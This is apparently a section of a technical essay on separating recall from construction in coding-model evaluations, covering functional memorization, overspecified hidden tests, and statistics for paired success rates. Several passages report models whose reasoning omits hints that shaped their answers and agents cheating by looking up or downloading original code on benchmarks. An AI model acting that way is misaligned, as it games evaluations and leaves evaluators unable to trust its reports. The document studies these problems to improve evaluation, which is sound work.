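Two programs can share many sequences even if neither programmer has seen the other's code. Some matches come from common idioms. For example, many Python programs open a text file with `with open(path, "r", encoding="utf-8") as f:`. This line has 14 tokens if each quoted string counts as one, so it contains three 12-token sequences.

Other matches occur because a problem has one natural solution. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is usually written in Python as `while b: a, b = b, a % b`. The line is 12 tokens long, and a model that worked out the method could easily write the same one, especially if the task had already named the numbers `a` and `b`.

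The specification can also determine some of the submitted text. Hidden tests call the submitted functions by name, so a fair specification must give those names. If it requires `def min_cut(graph, weights, start=0):`, every correct submission will contain that 12-token sequence. A project with many public functions could produce many matches this way, particularly if the functions are short.

The evaluator can remove some of these matches by ignoring any sequence that also appears in the specification or in a large sample of unrelated projects. Matches that come from a natural solution are harder to remove, because they appear only in programs for the same problem. To remove those, the evaluator needs other programs written from the same specification, either by people who haven't seen the original or by models trained before it was published.

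The eight low-overlap models in E2E-SWE are a rough comparison of this kind. Idioms, natural solutions and required names affected their code too, and even combined with anything the models remembered, these causes never produced an overlap above 33%. They are therefore unlikely to explain overlaps of 75% or more, but they could explain much of a 20% overlap, so an overlap that small is weak evidence of recall.

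Low overlap is also weak evidence that the model constructed its solution. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to rebuild 200 programs from the documentation and a working copy that they could run but not read. The models could use any programming language, and they chose the original's in only half of the 1,800 runs. In the other half, a token comparison would find almost no overlap, even if a model had translated remembered code line by line.

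Yang and colleagues also compared the structure of the programs. Solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median of 1,173 lines and three files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. This makes it unlikely that the models reproduced whole projects from memory, but they could still have retrieved the main algorithms and put them into fewer, longer functions.

### The same behaviour in different code

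Research on duplicated code distinguishes four kinds of copy. The first differs from the original only in spacing and comments, the second also has different names, and the third has some changed statements. The fourth does the same thing with different code. Comparing token sequences reliably detects the first kind but hardly ever detects the fourth.

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, developed a test for the fourth kind. In functional memorization, a model reproduces the behaviour of code from its training data in different text. They count a function as memorized in this way if it meets three conditions:

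1. The model's version behaves like the original on at least 80% of the test inputs.
2. The two texts differ enough to score below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure based on shared runs of one to four tokens.
3. A comparison model that did not train on this code fails the first condition.

The third condition is necessary because a model can also produce the same behaviour through general skill. For the comparison, the researchers used an earlier checkpoint of the same model, saved before the training stage that contained the functions under study.

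Both models received the function's name and parameters, along with up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but no description of what the function should do. A coding agent then ran the original and the two generated versions on about ten inputs. Two results counted as matching only if everything the agent recorded was identical, including returned values, errors, printed text and changes to files.

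In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 reproduced this logic in restructured code, which had a BLEU score of only 0.26 but matched the original's behaviour on 80% of the inputs. The earlier checkpoint wrote unrelated code that matched on none. A model can't work out such values from a function's name, so this is convincing evidence of recall.

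Across four open models and five programming languages, 0.3–3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. The larger Olmo 3 model had the highest rates, at 1.0–3.4%, compared with 0.7–2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version. These rates don't apply to code in general, because the researchers selected functions with distinctive logic, such as business rules.

Text comparison and behaviour comparison mostly found different functions. For the larger Olmo 3 model, 92.2% of the functions that the behaviour tests flagged fell below the threshold for text similarity. Text comparison also flagged functions of its own, but 66.9% of all those it flagged did not behave like the original, and many of these shared only standard code or comments with the original. An evaluator who relies on text alone will therefore miss most cases where a model reproduces the logic of its training data.

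Some of the functions that met all three conditions may not be memorized. The later training stage contained much more than the functions under study, and Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made the model better at programming in general. The third condition may also exclude functions that were memorized, because some of the functions had already appeared in earlier training and the comparison model may have memorized them too.

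Running the code took two minutes per function in Python and five in Rust, so the researchers also tried faster methods. The best was a judge model that read both versions. It detected 68% of the functions with matching behaviour and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Only about 2% of the Python functions in this test had matching behaviour, so among 5,000 functions the judge would correctly flag about 67 and wrongly flag about 49. Someone would still have to run the flagged code.

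Meeus and colleagues also looked for near-duplicates of the Python functions in Olmo 3's training data. Functions whose behaviour the model reproduced in different text had an average of 83 near-duplicates that were close in meaning but not in wording, while functions it didn't reproduce had 14. This is another reason to count independent programs as well as copies as available implementations. Many near-duplicates may also mean that a function does a common job, which would make it easier to construct.

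### Using behaviour as evidence in a coding test

Meeus and colleagues could treat matching behaviour as a sign of recall because they didn't tell the model what the function should do. In a coding test, the task specifies what the function should do, so every correct solution matches the reference implementation's behaviour on the graded inputs. The evaluator therefore has to look for signs of recall in behaviour that the task doesn't specify.

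In the Stoer–Wagner task, for example, two sets of links can have the same lowest total weight, and the task may accept either. The task may also leave the answer undefined for a network with only one point, where there is nothing to split. The evaluator can run the submitted program and the published ones on such inputs, separately from the graded tests. If the submitted program and a published one both return −1 for a single point, that is weak evidence of recall, since many programmers use −1 to mean "no answer". The evidence is stronger if the two programs also choose the same set of links in 20 ties, and programs by people who worked from the task description alone match the published one much less often.

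Shared bugs are even more useful for detecting recall. If a published program fails on networks with more than 65,535 points because it stores point numbers in 16 bits, and the submitted code fails at the same size, the model has probably learned that program or a related one. The evaluator should check that the task didn't suggest the limit.

This check works only if the model keeps the original code's arbitrary choices. If a model recalls the method but handles ties and unusual inputs in its own way, the check can't distinguish it from a model that constructed the whole solution.

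### What the reasoning transcript adds

Many models write out their reasoning before or between their actions, and an evaluator can search this reasoning for signs of recall. The best evidence is a correct, specific detail that the model had no other way of knowing. For example, OpenAI found a transcript in which GPT-5.2 recalled the `edit_only` parameter. A remark such as "this is the standard minimum-cut problem" shows only that the model knows the concept, which the evaluator may have required when choosing the task.

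A transcript that doesn't mention a remembered solution is weak evidence that the model didn't use one. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier tests in which researchers added a hint to a question and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in as few as 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young extended the test to 12 open models and concluded that how often models acknowledge hints varies with their design, their training and the kind of hint. These tests used multiple-choice questions and hints in the prompt, so the percentages don't apply to remembered code. But if a model often fails to mention a hint it has just read, there is little reason to expect it to report what it remembers from training.

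A detailed derivation doesn't prove construction either, because a model can retrieve an algorithm and then write out its textbook explanation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines a related problem using school mathematics questions whose steps a program can check. It notes that if correct answers often come with invalid derivations, the written steps aren't straightforward evidence of how the model reached the answer.

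Some experiments change the model's reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and replacing it with filler. On a coding task, an evaluator with enough control over the model could stop the reasoning early and ask for the program. If the model writes the same correct program, it didn't need the rest of the reasoning. It may have recalled the program, or the task may have been easy enough to solve without written reasoning, so the evaluator would need new tasks of similar difficulty for comparison.

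The pattern of work in a transcript can also mislead, because a model may write a whole program in one step out of habit rather than from memory. GPT-5.4 seems to have this habit. In ProgramBench, it typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, but the code didn't pass as many as 95% of the tests on any of the 200 tasks.

Transcripts are also hard to judge consistently. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and had nine judge models read each transcript to decide whether the agent had cheated, mainly by looking up the source code. For the three stronger models, the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks. A single dissent among nine may count as disagreement, so the majority could still have been right most of the time. Judges will probably find recall harder to identify than lookup, because recall doesn't require a visible command. Transcript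 judgments can also conflict with code comparisons. Muthupandiyan and colleagues' judge flagged five of Qwen3.8-2.4T's six ProteinMPNN runs, although almost none of the model's code matched the original.

The security company Endor Labs nevertheless adjusts scores based on such judgments. It asks agents to write code that was once part of a security fix, without telling them so. Several automatic signals flag suspicious runs, a judge model reviews each one, and Endor Labs removes confirmed cases from the score. It confirmed cheating by Claude Fable 5 on 38 of 200 tasks and attributed almost all of it to memorized fixes. Compagna's *Best in Class, Novel in Method* also reports 38 confirmed cases for Claude Opus 5, again mostly due to recall. According to Endor Labs, instructions in the prompt can largely stop agents from looking up fixes, but they can't remove what a model learned in training.

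A case is confirmed here if a judge model agreed with the signals, so the count depends on how often the whole process is wrong. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the tasks where the model recalled nothing, up to ten of the 38 cases could be false alarms. As with probes, testing on tasks whose fixes were written after the training cutoff would reveal this error rate, provided the agent can't look the fixes up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 5.

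## Checking that the tests do not reward prior knowledge by accident

A model can benefit from what it learned about a project even if it writes every line of the solution itself. This happens when the hidden tests require something the task description doesn't mention, and the model can supply it because it knows the original project.

Suppose the Rust task asks for a function that returns the weight of the minimum cut but doesn't name the function. The hidden tests call `global_min_cut`, the name in the reference implementation. A model that writes a correct program but names its function `min_cut` fails because the name doesn't match. Another model works out the algorithm just as the first one did, but it passes because it has seen the original project and uses the right name.

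Suppose the tests for 20 of 100 tasks require specific names that the task descriptions don't give, and two models each write working code for 70% of the tasks. Both pass 56 of the other 80 tasks. On these 20, each writes 14 working programs, but the tests accept only those with the right names. If one model knows the names for half of its 14 programs and the other knows none, they score 63% and 56% despite equal programming ability. Comparing the submitted code with the original wouldn't reveal this advantage, since a name is a single token.

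Such gaps also distort comparisons between old and new tasks. A model can't know the names in a project that appeared after its training cutoff, so it will fail more of the new tasks even if it never recalled a solution to an old one. The evaluator could easily mistake these extra failures for a weak ability to construct solutions.

### What a hidden test may check

The inputs to a test can be secret, but the specification should state every requirement the test checks. *Relic* (2026) illustrates this with file formats. If the specification asks a program to read all valid JSON files, the tests can use any valid JSON file, including ones the model has never seen. But if it asks for JSON and CSV, a test with a YAML file checks an unstated requirement.

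No specification lists everything, though, and programmers can learn many details from the existing code, such as which kind of error its functions raise. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, therefore imagine competent developers who work on the project and have read the specification, but not the tests or the original fix. The tests are fair if every reasonable correct fix these developers might write would pass, and overspecified if some would fail.

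One example comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. In the bug report, a date field crashes when someone submits a very large year. The hidden test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that appears nowhere in the report. A fix that returns the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

*Longtail-SWE* (2026) reports a similar case. The task required a program to accept descriptions in one text format, but the tests also required it to convert descriptions already written in another. After the benchmark's makers removed the extra requirement, three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 passed unchanged.

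Larger tasks have more room for such gaps. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) has 98 tasks, each a stage in the development of one of seven projects. The specifications average 1,348 words and the reference implementations change an average of 27.4 files, so it would be hard for a specification to state every name and value that matters.

### What OpenAI found in two benchmarks

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced details of one implementation. In 26, the tests checked functions that weren't requested in the task description, and the remaining seven had other problems.

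In a task of the first kind, the bug report is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the report doesn't mention. If the submitted code has no function with that name, the import fails and none of the tests in that file can run. A task of the second kind comes from a change to SymPy, a mathematics package, that fixed three bugs in one function. The tests check all three fixes, but the task description covers only one of the bugs.

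Both kinds of defect favour a model that knows the project, as with GPT-5.2 and the `edit_only` parameter.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the 138 tasks are a selected hard subset, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Unfair tests cause failures, so tasks with unfair tests will be overrepresented in a sample of tasks that o3 often failed. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%.

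But the other 362 tasks may well include defects that matter for measuring recall, because an audit that starts from a model's failures misses the tasks that prior knowledge helped the model pass. If o3 had remembered `get_annotation` and passed the pylint task every time, the engineers would never have looked at it.

For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used an automatic filter that looked at the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only those received a full review. One review, by AI agents and a researcher, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). Another, by five engineers per task, found 249 (34.1%). The estimate of about 30% comes from these two results.

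Both percentages assume that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound, so the true share of flawed tasks could be higher. It could also be lower if the reviewers were too strict. The engineers formed their own opinions first but could then consult the filter's analysis, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

The 30% also includes tasks whose tests check too little and let incomplete programs pass, so it isn't the share of tasks that reject correct programs. The engineers chose this kind of weak testing as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

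*SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks, including 141 (19% of all tasks) mainly because of unstated test requirements. Another 247 had faults in the grading software or the test environment. The total is much higher than OpenAI's partly because it includes any task whose own files changed, even if the change only stopped the grader from running unrelated tests.

### Judging every task

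Aggarwal and Hu avoided the selection problem by auditing every task in SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. Two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's specification and tests, but not the project's code or the reference fix. Each judge listed what the tests require and classified each requirement as stated in the specification, settled by existing code or convention, or left open. For every open choice, the judge described a correct fix that would fail the tests. It then scored the task from 1 (fine) to 4 (significantly overspecified). A task counted as overspecified only if both judges gave it at least 3.

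On 206 tasks with known answers, the judges together flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks and 4 of the 94 fair ones. They then flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

The judges probably make more mistakes on ordinary tasks than on the 206 test cases, where the answers were unusually clear because three human reviewers had agreed unanimously on most of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges' agreement with each other was 0.82 on those cases and about 0.6 on the full benchmarks. The judges also couldn't look in the project for details missing from the specification, so they may have flagged some requirements that an agent could have found there.

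On average, the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks make up less than a quarter of the benchmark but almost two thirds of these submissions' failures. The gap in solve rates exceeded 50 percentage points at every difficulty level, so general difficulty doesn't explain it.

To check whether the failed patches were correct, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the overspecified tests and regraded 2,186 patches, of which 61% passed. When they made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed. Loosening a test can let wrong patches through, so some of the 61% may still be incorrect.

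If all the newly accepted patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. The gap between two submissions could therefore change by up to 27 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points, which is enough to change the order of submissions with similar scores.

The study doesn't establish how some submissions passed the flagged tasks. The agents may have guessed the required detail, followed a common convention or remembered the original fix, which is a real possibility on a benchmark that models have partly memorized. Four of the tasks that the judges flagged in the validation set were solved by nearly every leading submission. Aggarwal and Hu infer that agents generally make the choices these tests require, but shared memory of the public fixes would produce the same result.

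An evaluator can still use such tasks to test for recall, since returning exactly "0-0-0" is an arbitrary choice that suggests the model is recalling the original code. But these tasks shouldn't count towards the score for construction.

### Discovering behaviour and implementing it

ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program they can run but not read, avoids the problem of unstated names. Yang and colleagues' tests run the rebuilt program and compare its printed output, file changes and exit code with the original's, so the agent can name its functions as it likes.

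The agent has to find out what the original program does before reproducing it. Suppose the original sorts a table and puts rows with empty cells last. An agent that never tries a table with an empty cell may put those rows first. It would then fail the test, although it could easily have written the right version if it had known.

The record of the agent's commands helps distinguish the possible causes. For each behaviour the tests check, the evaluator searches the record for a point where the agent observed it or read about it.

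| Evidence that the agent encountered the behaviour | Test passed | Test failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The agent discovered and implemented it | It probably had trouble implementing it |
| No | It may have used prior knowledge, a convention or a lucky guess | It probably didn't discover it |

*SWE-Recreation* (2026) kept records of this kind while five systems rebuilt 16 web applications. Of the 2,503 requirement-system pairs with usable records, only 583 (23%) had evidence that the system had reached the required behaviour while exploring. The paper warns that missing evidence doesn't prove an omission. An agent can also infer a behaviour from something similar, so the lower row of the table is less certain than the upper one.

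The evaluator could get stronger evidence by supplying the missing knowledge, as in the experiments with contest explanations. Some agents would receive a list of all the behaviours that the tests cover, without the test inputs or expected outputs. If they scored much higher than agents without the list, that would suggest that most of the original failures came from incomplete exploration.

ProgramBench's published scores combine recall and construction. None of the nine models passed all the tests for any program, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. The models differed widely in how much they explored, with a median of 17 commands for GPT-5.4 and 868 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But taking more steps was only weakly associated with passing more tests (a correlation of 0.27), so longer exploration alone probably wouldn't have fixed the low scores.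 These models are from early 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current ones.

Prior knowledge can still help because the programs include SQLite, FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, whose behaviour people have discussed online for years. Yang and colleagues tried to limit recall by requiring models to write in a different programming language from the original program's. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did worse under this rule, while the three GPT models did slightly better. The rule makes it harder to copy memorised code, but knowledge of the program's behaviour, such as what PHP prints after a certain error, can help in any language.

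Some agents look for the answer in their surroundings, for example by downloading the original source code, which is neither recall nor construction.

### Behaviour that the documentation leaves out

The essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that the tests can check behaviour that an agent has no reasonable way to find. In the extreme case, a program could behave normally except when it receives one secret string. An agent could run the program for years without trying that string.

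The essay gives a real example, seqtk, a program that processes biological sequences. Two of its subcommands appear in the hidden tests but not in the documentation given to the agent being tested. One finds runs of a repeated letter, and the other counts short sequences. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code and found both subcommands there.

The ProgramBench paper anticipates the essay's objection. Yang and colleagues argue that the original program is the complete specification, because an agent can run any command that the tests run and see the result. They treat finding obscure cases as part of the challenge. They agree that a test would be unfair if an agent had no way to observe the behaviour being tested, but report reviewing all 200 tasks and finding no tests that use undocumented options or subcommands.

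The seqtk example contradicts that finding, so the review seems to have missed at least one case. The argument that agents can observe everything is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can observe a subcommand's result only if it thinks to type the subcommand's name. A model that has learned seqtk's source code may know both names, while an equally skilled model that hasn't would have to guess them. These tests therefore reward prior knowledge even though they check only what the program does.

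A few tests that reward prior knowledge can decide the main score, because a task counts as solved only if every test passes. The median task has 770 tests. Even if all of them were fair, a model that passes each one independently with a probability of 99.9% would solve the task only 46% of the time. If the model had no way of passing one of the tests, it would never solve the task. Reporting the share of tests passed reduces this problem, but it gives a test of a minor error message the same weight as a test of a central function.

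MirrorCode, a similar benchmark, uses four programs vetted by hand that, according to Yang and colleagues, seemed feasible for a human engineer to rebuild under similar constraints. Yang and colleagues decided against hand selection because people disagree about which behaviour is meaningful and because it doesn't scale. For an evaluator who wants to measure construction, vetting is probably worth the smaller number of tasks. A large set gives a precise score, but that doesn't help if some of the score depends on knowing undocumented commands.

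### Tracing each check to the specification

An audit should begin with a list of everything the hidden tests check, including names, the order of arguments, exact messages, sorting, rounding and time limits. For each item, the evaluator notes where a model without prior knowledge could learn it. Part of the list for the Rust task might look like this:

| What the tests check | Where a model could learn it | What to do |
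|---|---|---|
| The function's name is `global_min_cut` | Nowhere | State the name |
| The sample network gives 3 | The definition of the cheapest cut | Keep the test |
| A network with one point gives −1 | Nowhere | Accept any result or remove the test |
| The program handles 10,000 links within two seconds | Nowhere | State the limit |

*E2E-SWE* traced its tests in this way and had one reviewer judge fairness without access to the original project. A reviewer who knows the project can fill a gap without noticing it.

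*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) used three reviewers from different model families and accepted a specification only if all three considered it specific enough. After the first round, 1,699 specifications were still in dispute, with 8,539 complaints about missing information. The reviewers didn't see the reference fix, but they and the specification's authors did see the hidden tests, so the specifications and tests are not independent, as the paper acknowledges. An author who has read the tests may describe exactly what they check and leave out other things a real user would want.

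Adding missing information can also give away too much. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) distinguishes between names the model would otherwise have to guess to match the interface and names that reveal how to build the solution. Giving the model the name `global_min_cut` is harmless because it only repeats the task. But if the tests also call an internal function named `merge_last_two_points`, giving that name would reveal a step of the Stoer–Wagner algorithm. The evaluator should remove that check, or drop the task if there is no other way to test the result.

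*SWE-Bench Pro V2* follows a similar rule. Its instructions must state any new behaviour that the tests check, but not how the reference implementation produces it. The benchmark dropped tasks whose tests depended on how the original programmer happened to write the code.

### Using solvers who don't know the project

Next, the evaluator should have people solve the task from the specification alone. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a second engineer implemented each revised instruction without having seen the original task or the reference fix. The revision went into the benchmark only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests.

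A single solver may pass an overspecified test by luck. If half of all competent programmers would make the choice the test requires, one solver will miss the defect half the time, but three independent solvers will all miss it only 12.5% of the time. When several solvers fail the same check with programs that otherwise work, the specification is the likely cause.

Models cost less than human solvers, but a model that remembers the project may supply a name missing from the specification and pass, which makes the specification look complete. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another repaired version of the benchmark, relied on trial runs by models to check its changes, so it may have missed gaps of this kind. If the evaluator has to use models, their training cutoffs should be earlier than the project's publication. For an old public project, human solvers who have never used it are safer.

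### Reviewing failures and suspicious passes

Finally, the evaluator should run several agents on every task and read the failed programs next to the tests that rejected them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* did this with four combinations of model and agent software. In one task, two of the four followed the instructions and reported the name `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample` because the reference implementation removes `.app`, but the instructions didn't mention this.

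A comparison of instructions, tests and reference fixes flagged 161 tasks, and a review of failures flagged 39 more that the comparison had missed. A flag from the judge model isn't enough to show that a task is flawed. Engineers checked all 200 tasks and left 45 unchanged because the reported problem wasn't real. The most common mistaken report was that the instructions gave away the solution.

The evaluator should also read some of the programs that passed, especially where a test checks a value or name that the specification doesn't contain. Prior knowledge is most likely to have raised the score in those cases, and a review of failures would miss them.

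A task that nobody solves may still be fair. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* kept 575 specifications that no agent had solved in blind attempts, because reviewers judged that the specifications contained enough information. Dropping every unsolved task would make the remaining set easier and the score for construction too high.

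## Calculating and reporting separate success rates

Once the tests are fair, the evaluator can calculate separate success rates. This section follows one invented example from the raw counts to the final claim.

An evaluator takes 100 tasks from a benchmark published in early 2026, whose solutions are online. For each published task, the familiar form, the evaluator writes an unfamiliar form by altering a rule, as in the binary search on a list with the even numbers first. The model can explain the idea behind both forms, but a search finds no code for the unfamiliar ones. The model attempts each form once.

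| | Solved in unfamiliar form | Failed in unfamiliar form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved in familiar form** | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| **Failed in familiar form** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

### The paired difference

The model solves 90% of the tasks in the familiar form and 55% in the unfamiliar form, a drop of 35 percentage points. Pairs with the same result in both forms cancel out, so the drop depends only on the 40 pairs solved just in the familiar form (b) and the five solved just in the unfamiliar form (c). For n pairs,

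difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the difference. Here it is √(45 − 35²/100)/100, or 5.7 points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is about 24 to 46 points.

*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) used this formula to compare models' answers to the same 100 questions before and after further training. Its standard errors were 18–91% of what they would have been if the two sets of answers had come from different questions. In the invented example, pairing hardly reduces the standard error, which is 5.8 points without it. The model solved the unfamiliar form of 56% of the tasks it had solved in the familiar form and 50% of those it had failed, so success on one form barely predicts success on the other.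 Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing because questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for another. Results on two forms of one task may be less closely related, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on pairing to make up for a small number of tasks.

The formula is less reliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of known difficulty and found that with 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval for a single score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model solves all 20 tasks in a test, the usual interval has zero width, which would mean certainty that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which would run from 84% to 100% in that case. For the two rates in the example, the Wilson intervals are 83–94% and 45–64%.

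*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses Newcombe's interval, which builds on Wilson's, for the difference between success rates. Here that interval runs from 23 to 46 points, so the simple formula is adequate. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such comparisons and notes that all the library's methods are decades old.

The 40 pairs solved only in the familiar form can't all be counted as recall. A model with a 50% chance of solving each form of a task will solve only the familiar form a quarter of the time by luck. The altered rule may also make some tasks harder, even for a model that remembers nothing.

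### Subtracting a comparison group's drop

The evaluator gives the same 100 pairs to a comparison group to estimate how much harder the altered rule makes the tasks. In the example, the group consists of models whose training cutoffs fall before the benchmark appeared, so their training covered the general ideas but couldn't have included the published solutions. These models score 80% on the familiar form and 60% on the unfamiliar one.

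| | Familiar form | Unfamiliar form | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 90% | 55% | 35 | 2.0 |
| Comparison group | 80% | 60% | 20 | 1.0 |
| Excess drop | | | 15 | 1.0 |

The tested model is 10 points ahead of the comparison group on the familiar form and five points behind on the unfamiliar one. Its excess drop is 35 − 20, or 15 points. This subtraction assumes that without the published solutions, the tested model would have lost the same 20 points as the comparison group.

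The assumption can fail badly if the two forms differ in another way that affects the tested model more than the comparison group. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) compared scores on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, with scores on MathQA, a similar test. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model scored 39 points higher on GSM8k than expected from the other models' results. The researchers suspect the test format caused this, because GSM8k lets a model write out its reasoning, which Phi-2's training emphasized, while MathQA required an answer in a single token. An evaluator who looked only at the subtraction would have attributed the 39 points to leaked problems.

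The comparison group may also have had some exposure. In that case its drop is too large, and the excess drop understates the effect of exposure on the tested model.

### Points and log-odds

A drop in percentage points can mean different things at different starting scores. An alternative is to compare log-odds. If p is the success rate,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, for 90% and 0.20 for 55%, so the tested model's drop is 2.00. The comparison group's drop is 1.39 − 0.41, or 0.98. The excess is about 1.0, so the tested model's odds of success fell by a further factor of 2.8.

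Both methods give similar answers near the middle of the scale. The tested model scored 55% on the unfamiliar form and 90% on the familiar form. Adding the comparison group's drop to the 55% gives a predicted familiar-form score of 75% if the drop is measured in percentage points, or 76.5% if it is measured in log-odds. Exposure would therefore account for 15 points by the first method and 13.5 by the second.

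The methods give different predictions near 0% or 100%. If the tested model had scored 85% on the unfamiliar form, adding 20 points would predict an impossible 105% on the familiar one, while using log-odds would predict 94%. But log-odds are very sensitive to single results near the extremes. One more success out of 100 changes them by 0.04 at a score of 50% and by 0.70 at 98%, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds. A perfect score also hides part of any effect of recall, because the score can't go any higher.

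With enough comparison models, the evaluator doesn't have to choose either scale. Dekoninck and colleagues fit a curve through the scores of about 20 reference models on both tests and use it to predict the tested model's score. In their illustration, a model that scores 60% on the reference test is predicted to score 37% on the original but scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. They checked the method on models they had deliberately trained on half of a benchmark, and used the other half to measure the true effect. The estimates followed the true effects closely. The only clear overestimates were for three models that scored perfectly on the half they had trained on.

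### How certain the excess is

The excess drop is less certain than either drop alone, because it contains the chance errors of both. Suppose the comparison group is a single model that solved 28 pairs only in the familiar form and eight only in the unfamiliar one. Its drop then has a standard error of 5.7 points, about the same as the tested model's. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the excess is

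√(5.7² + 5.7²) ≈ 8.1 points

and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 31 points. So the evaluator can be confident that the tested model does worse on the unfamiliar form, but not that it loses more than a model without exposure would.

On the log-odds scale, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.0 and just excludes zero. An evaluator who picked the scale after seeing both intervals could therefore pick the one that gave the conclusion they wanted. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* avoided this kind of choice by fixing its main comparisons in writing before running its main set of questions and labelling the other comparisons exploratory.

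More tasks would settle the matter. Miller gives a formula for the number needed. For a difference δ and a variance v per pair, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will detect the difference 80% of the time if

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

In the example, v is 0.65 and δ is 0.15, so the evaluator would need about 226 pairs. Adding more comparison models would also help. Since all the models attempt the same pairs, it is better to calculate the excess separately for each pair and use the spread of those values than to assume the errors are independent.

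### What the gains from help mean

The evaluator now repeats the unfamiliar form but gives the model help. The model solves 62% of the tasks when given an explanation of how to adapt the method to the altered rule, and 80% when also given some helper code.

| Condition | Pass rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar form, no help | 55% | |
| With an explanation | 62% | 7 points |
| With an explanation and helper code | 80% | 18 points |
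| Familiar form, no help | 90% | |

The seven-point gain suggests that on a few tasks, the model could write the code but hadn't worked out how to adapt the method. The further 18 points come from tasks where an explanation wasn't enough. As in the Brainfuck experiments, the helper code may have supplied a missing technique as well as finished code.

The smaller gain may be due to chance. If the explanation turned 11 failures into successes and four successes into failures, the interval for the seven points is about −0.5 to 14.5. If the helper code gained 20 tasks and lost two, the interval for its 18 points is about 10 to 26.

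The remaining 10 points between 80% and 90% aren't necessarily the contribution of recall, even though the model now has both the idea and part of the code. The altered tasks may be harder even with this help, and some may need code that the evaluator didn't supply. Recall could also contribute more than 10 points, because helper code that contains most of the solution would close a gap that recall had caused. The model had no help with the familiar form, and if an explanation raised that score from 90% to 94%, the gap under equal conditions would be 14 points. Giving the comparison group the same help would show how much of the remaining gap also appears in that group.

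As in NovelAPIBench, the gains depend on the order in which the helper code and explanation are added. Suppose the code without the explanation brings the model to 77%. Then the code adds 22 points if it comes first and 18 if second, while the explanation adds 7 if it comes first and 3 if second.

### Repeated runs

All these figures come from one attempt per task and condition, and a second attempt could give different results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. (Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.) The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model's answers identical, didn't remove the variation. *Identical Runs,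 Different Results* (2026), which covers the same study, reports that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36.

The evaluator should average the runs for each task before comparing the forms. If the model solves the familiar form of a task in five of five runs and the unfamiliar form in two of five, the difference for that task is 0.6. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is still 100. Treating five runs of 100 tasks as 500 separate tasks would make the interval too narrow, because runs of the same task tend to have the same result.

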